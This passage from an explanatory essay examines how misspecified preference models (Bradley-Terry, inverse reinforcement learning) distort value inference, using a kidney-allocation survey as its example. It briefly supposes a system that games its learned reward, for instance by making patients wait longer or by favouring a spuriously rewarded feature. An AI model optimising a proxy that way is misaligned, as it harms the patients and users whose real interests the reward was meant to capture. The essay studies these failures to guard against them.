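Suppose participant 17 also gives 0.1 points per year of life gained, and the researcher has estimated that weight correctly. A patient with one dependent and 14 years to gain is worth 2.4 points, and one with two dependents and 10 years to gain is worth 2.0. The fit with 0.49 points per dependent gives them scores of 1.89 and 1.98, so using it would select the wrong patient. The loss is 0.4 points, equivalent to four years of life. Among patients with at most two dependents, this fit loses at most about half a point on a single choice.

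That limit disappears when a system searches a large pool for the highest score. The fitted model gives a patient with eight dependents and 5 years to gain a score of 4.42, and a patient with one dependent and 30 years to gain a score of 3.49. Their true values are 1.5 and 4.0, so the error now means 25 fewer years of life gained. The survey included nobody with eight dependents, and the search selects such patients because the model overrates them most.

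A model can also rank every pair of patients correctly and still get the strengths of the preferences wrong. For example, four patients might have true values of 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and the model might score them 8, 3, 3 and 0. If two kidneys must go either to the first and last patients or to the middle two, the true totals are 4 and 5, but the model's totals are 8 and 6, so it favours the wrong option. Evaluating a policy that affects thousands of patients means adding up thousands of such errors. Comparing policies that treat different numbers of patients is harder still, because choices between patients don't determine what a score of zero means.

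Finally, a model can predict choices correctly for the wrong reasons. Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted waiting time as a sign of medical urgency. A model that gives points for each year waited will predict their choices well if longer waits and greater urgency go together. But a system that controlled the waiting list could raise its total score by making patients wait longer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of confusion, in which people favour a situation partly for what it will lead to, but the learning method treats it as valuable in itself. In the paper's constructed example, even slightly confusing means with ends produces severely misaligned behaviour, though one example can't show how common this is.

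| Error | Ranking two ordinary patients | Adding up benefits over many patients | Searching for extreme options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Harmful, but often a small loss | Harmful | Harmful, possibly a very large loss |
| Right order, wrong strength | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless if the system just takes the top option |
| Right predictions, wrong reasons | Harmless | Harmless if the patients resemble those in the survey | Harmful |

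For AI systems, the damage also depends on how strongly training optimises the learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes this reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that people happened to reward. Training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a system gives two answers equally often. People would find the first acceptable 90% of the time and the second 50%, but only the second has the spurious feature. If the reward is 60% acceptability and 40% spurious feature, the first answer scores 0.54 and the second 0.70. Before training, 70% of the system's answers are acceptable. This falls to 57% with λ = 0.1 and to 50% with λ = 0.02.

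### When is misfit harmless?

Deciding which of two patients should come first requires knowing only which one people value more. If people choose that patient more than half the time, the majority answer for each pair gives the right order when there are enough answers, however the noise in their choices is distributed.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make a similar case for training language models. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several outputs needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks outputs as the true utility does. It need not predict the probability of each choice, so developers could replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier. Their guarantee has three conditions:

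- Each option has a fixed true utility.
- The probability that an answer agrees with the true order depends only on the size of the utility gap, and rises with it from one half towards 1.
- The fitted model agrees with almost all of the recorded answers, and those answers are themselves reliable for almost all pairs.

The last condition is very demanding. If a model disagrees with a share c of the answers, the bound guarantees, at best, that the model orders a share 1 − 4√c of pairs correctly. At the 90% accuracy of the kidney models, that share is below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee is better than a coin toss only above about 98.4% agreement, which is impossible to reach for a person who wavers on contested pairs. The weakness is more in the proof than in the idea, since a model with the right utilities and the wrong noise curve can rank patients perfectly while disagreeing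 with many noisy answers.

The other conditions better explain when the fitted order is correct. Xing's example violates the second condition because choices between A and C are less reliable than choices between B and C, even though the gap in utility is larger. Participant 17's choices satisfy that condition, but the fit still gets the order wrong because no linear score can give one point for having dependents, regardless of how many there are. We can therefore be relaxed about the noise only if the formula for utility is flexible enough.

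Later work does not assume a particular noise curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards, and develops training methods that work when the curve is unknown. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses only which of two behaviours people prefer and does not try to estimate how strongly they prefer it. This avoids one source of error, but it leaves out the preference strengths that anyone adding up benefits would need.

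### How much can a small modelling error distort the result?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the broader problem of inferring what someone wants from their actions, often over many steps. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they take an action more often the better it is for them. For a single choice between two options, the standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula.

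Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a method based on noisy rationality still identifies the best actions if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The method recovers the full ranking of *policies*, which may mix actions at random, only if it is wrong about nothing except how noisy the person is. This ranking is harder to recover because it depends on how much better one action is than another, not just on their order. For example, three treatments worth 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as three worth 0, 1.9 and 2, but a coin toss between the worst and the best is as good as the middle treatment in the first case and much worse in the second.

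Skalse and Abate's later results are more pessimistic. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can lead to a very large error about values. For example, someone who gives 0.001 points per year of life gained has a 50.25% chance of choosing a patient who would gain 10 more years than the other. Someone who gives −0.001 points has the opposite values but almost the same chance, 49.75%.

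This is less alarming than it sounds for people with clear preferences. Skalse and Abate measure the error after rescaling the values to a standard size, so reversing the values of a nearly indifferent person counts as much as reversing those of someone who cares deeply, even though the mistake matters little to the nearly indifferent person. They also prove that a slightly wrong assumption about how people discount the future can cause very large errors in the inferred values, but that applies to tasks with delayed consequences, and the models of the kidney task contain no discount rate.

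*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with a similar warning but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred values are badly wrong. This person is strongly attracted to the particular actions that the researcher recorded. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice, and the construction wouldn't work directly for paired comparisons, where there are only two possible answers and a strong attraction to one would be obvious.

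They then prove that the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the average mismatch in behaviour, where c measures how tightly the probability of each recorded choice constrains the person's values. In a Bradley-Terry model with one weight, and pairs that differ by one unit, the multiplier is about 10 if no gap in value exceeds 1 and about 113 if gaps reach 4. With several weights, the condition for this bound fails as they state it, because no single question can determine every weight. The condition would have to hold on average over the questions instead.

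Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people landing a spacecraft in a game. As they moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really played, the error in the inferred goal fell steadily. The goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which is easier to infer than several moral weights. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two sets of values, which can be small even when the two sets rank everything in opposite orders.

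Even a rough model of people's biases may help a lot. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that assuming noisy rationality badly damaged inference about people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness. Assuming the right type of bias often repaired much of the damage, even when the assumed strength was wrong. For participant 17, the equivalent would be to allow a jump at the first dependent without knowing its size.

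### Can choices show which answers are mistakes?

A better model of human error would have to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is more data on what people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't be enough. They split a person's behaviour into a set of values and a "planner", which is whatever turns those values into actions, with all its biases. Any values at all are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who usually favours patients with more years to gain might have any of these combinations:

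- They value exactly the choices they make, and never err.
- They value the opposite, and always do what is worst by their own lights.
- They value nothing, and answer from habit.

All three predict every answer, past and future, equally well. Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner together, and show that these absurd explanations are among the simplest. Each takes a program only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour alone. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length.

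They also argue that a sensible account of someone's values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This claim is a conjecture, which they support with examples. But the reversed explanation alone shows that simplicity can't determine even whether a person favours saving life.

In practice, researchers avoid this problem by making assumptions about how choices relate to values. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people more often choose what they value more, which rules out the reversed explanation that they more often choose what they value less. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and no observation of choices can establish them. Hardly anyone would object to this one, but others are more controversial.

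### Describe people's judgements, or correct them?

If a participant favours whichever patient appears on the left, a flexible enough model will predict their choices better by giving patients points for being on the left. Every researcher would remove those points before using the model to allocate kidneys, because everyone agrees that the side of the screen is morally irrelevant. That agreement comes from outside the data.

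The weight on obesity is harder to interpret. A participant who passes over obese patients may think the operation is less likely to succeed, may hold the patients responsible for their condition, or may be prejudiced, and the fitted weight could be the same in all three cases. Participant 17's rule is also ambiguous. It might express a principle, that what matters is whether anybody relies on the patient, or it might be a shortcut that saves counting. Even if a model reproduces the rule perfectly, we can't tell from it which explanation is right. The linear fit, which smooths the rule into half a point per dependent, unintentionally changes the view attributed to the participant.

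One position is that the model should describe the judgements people actually make. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that imitating someone doesn't require inferring their true preferences. This approach keeps researchers from substituting their own opinions for the participant's. But it also preserves the participant's prejudices and the effects of tiredness, and an automated system would apply them to far more patients than the participant could.

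Others, including Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, want to correct the judgements towards what the person would say on reflection. Xing has a similar target, a "deliberative reward" that reflects all the relevant information, but defines it by the criterion that the "principal" wants people to apply. The principal is whoever the system is meant to serve, which may be a hospital or a company rather than the person answering. A correction can therefore replace that person's values while appearing only to remove their mistakes.

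Participants could make the decision themselves. A researcher could show participant 17 that the model treats one dependent and five alike, and ask whether they stand by that. This seems the fairest approach when the person is available, but it isn't neutral either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as small as question order, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They suggest looking instead for a small set of assumptions that people already share, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. They also note that such judgements vary between cultures, so even a small set might not be shared by everyone a system affects.

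If a person's values change, we also have to decide which of their judgements to use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports that earlier methods for modelling human error assumed that the person's behaviour stays fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning. If participants in the kidney survey get better at expressing their views with practice, their later answers deserve more weight, but if they are getting tired, their earlier answers do. If they have really changed their minds, there is a clear case for using their latest view, although someone who was swayed by a distressing news story the day before might prefer that we use their view from last month. The instability that researchers have measured so far doesn't show which of these is happening.

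If a person's trade-offs have changed between sessions, a single fit to all the sessions will give weights somewhere in between, which the person may not have accepted on any day.
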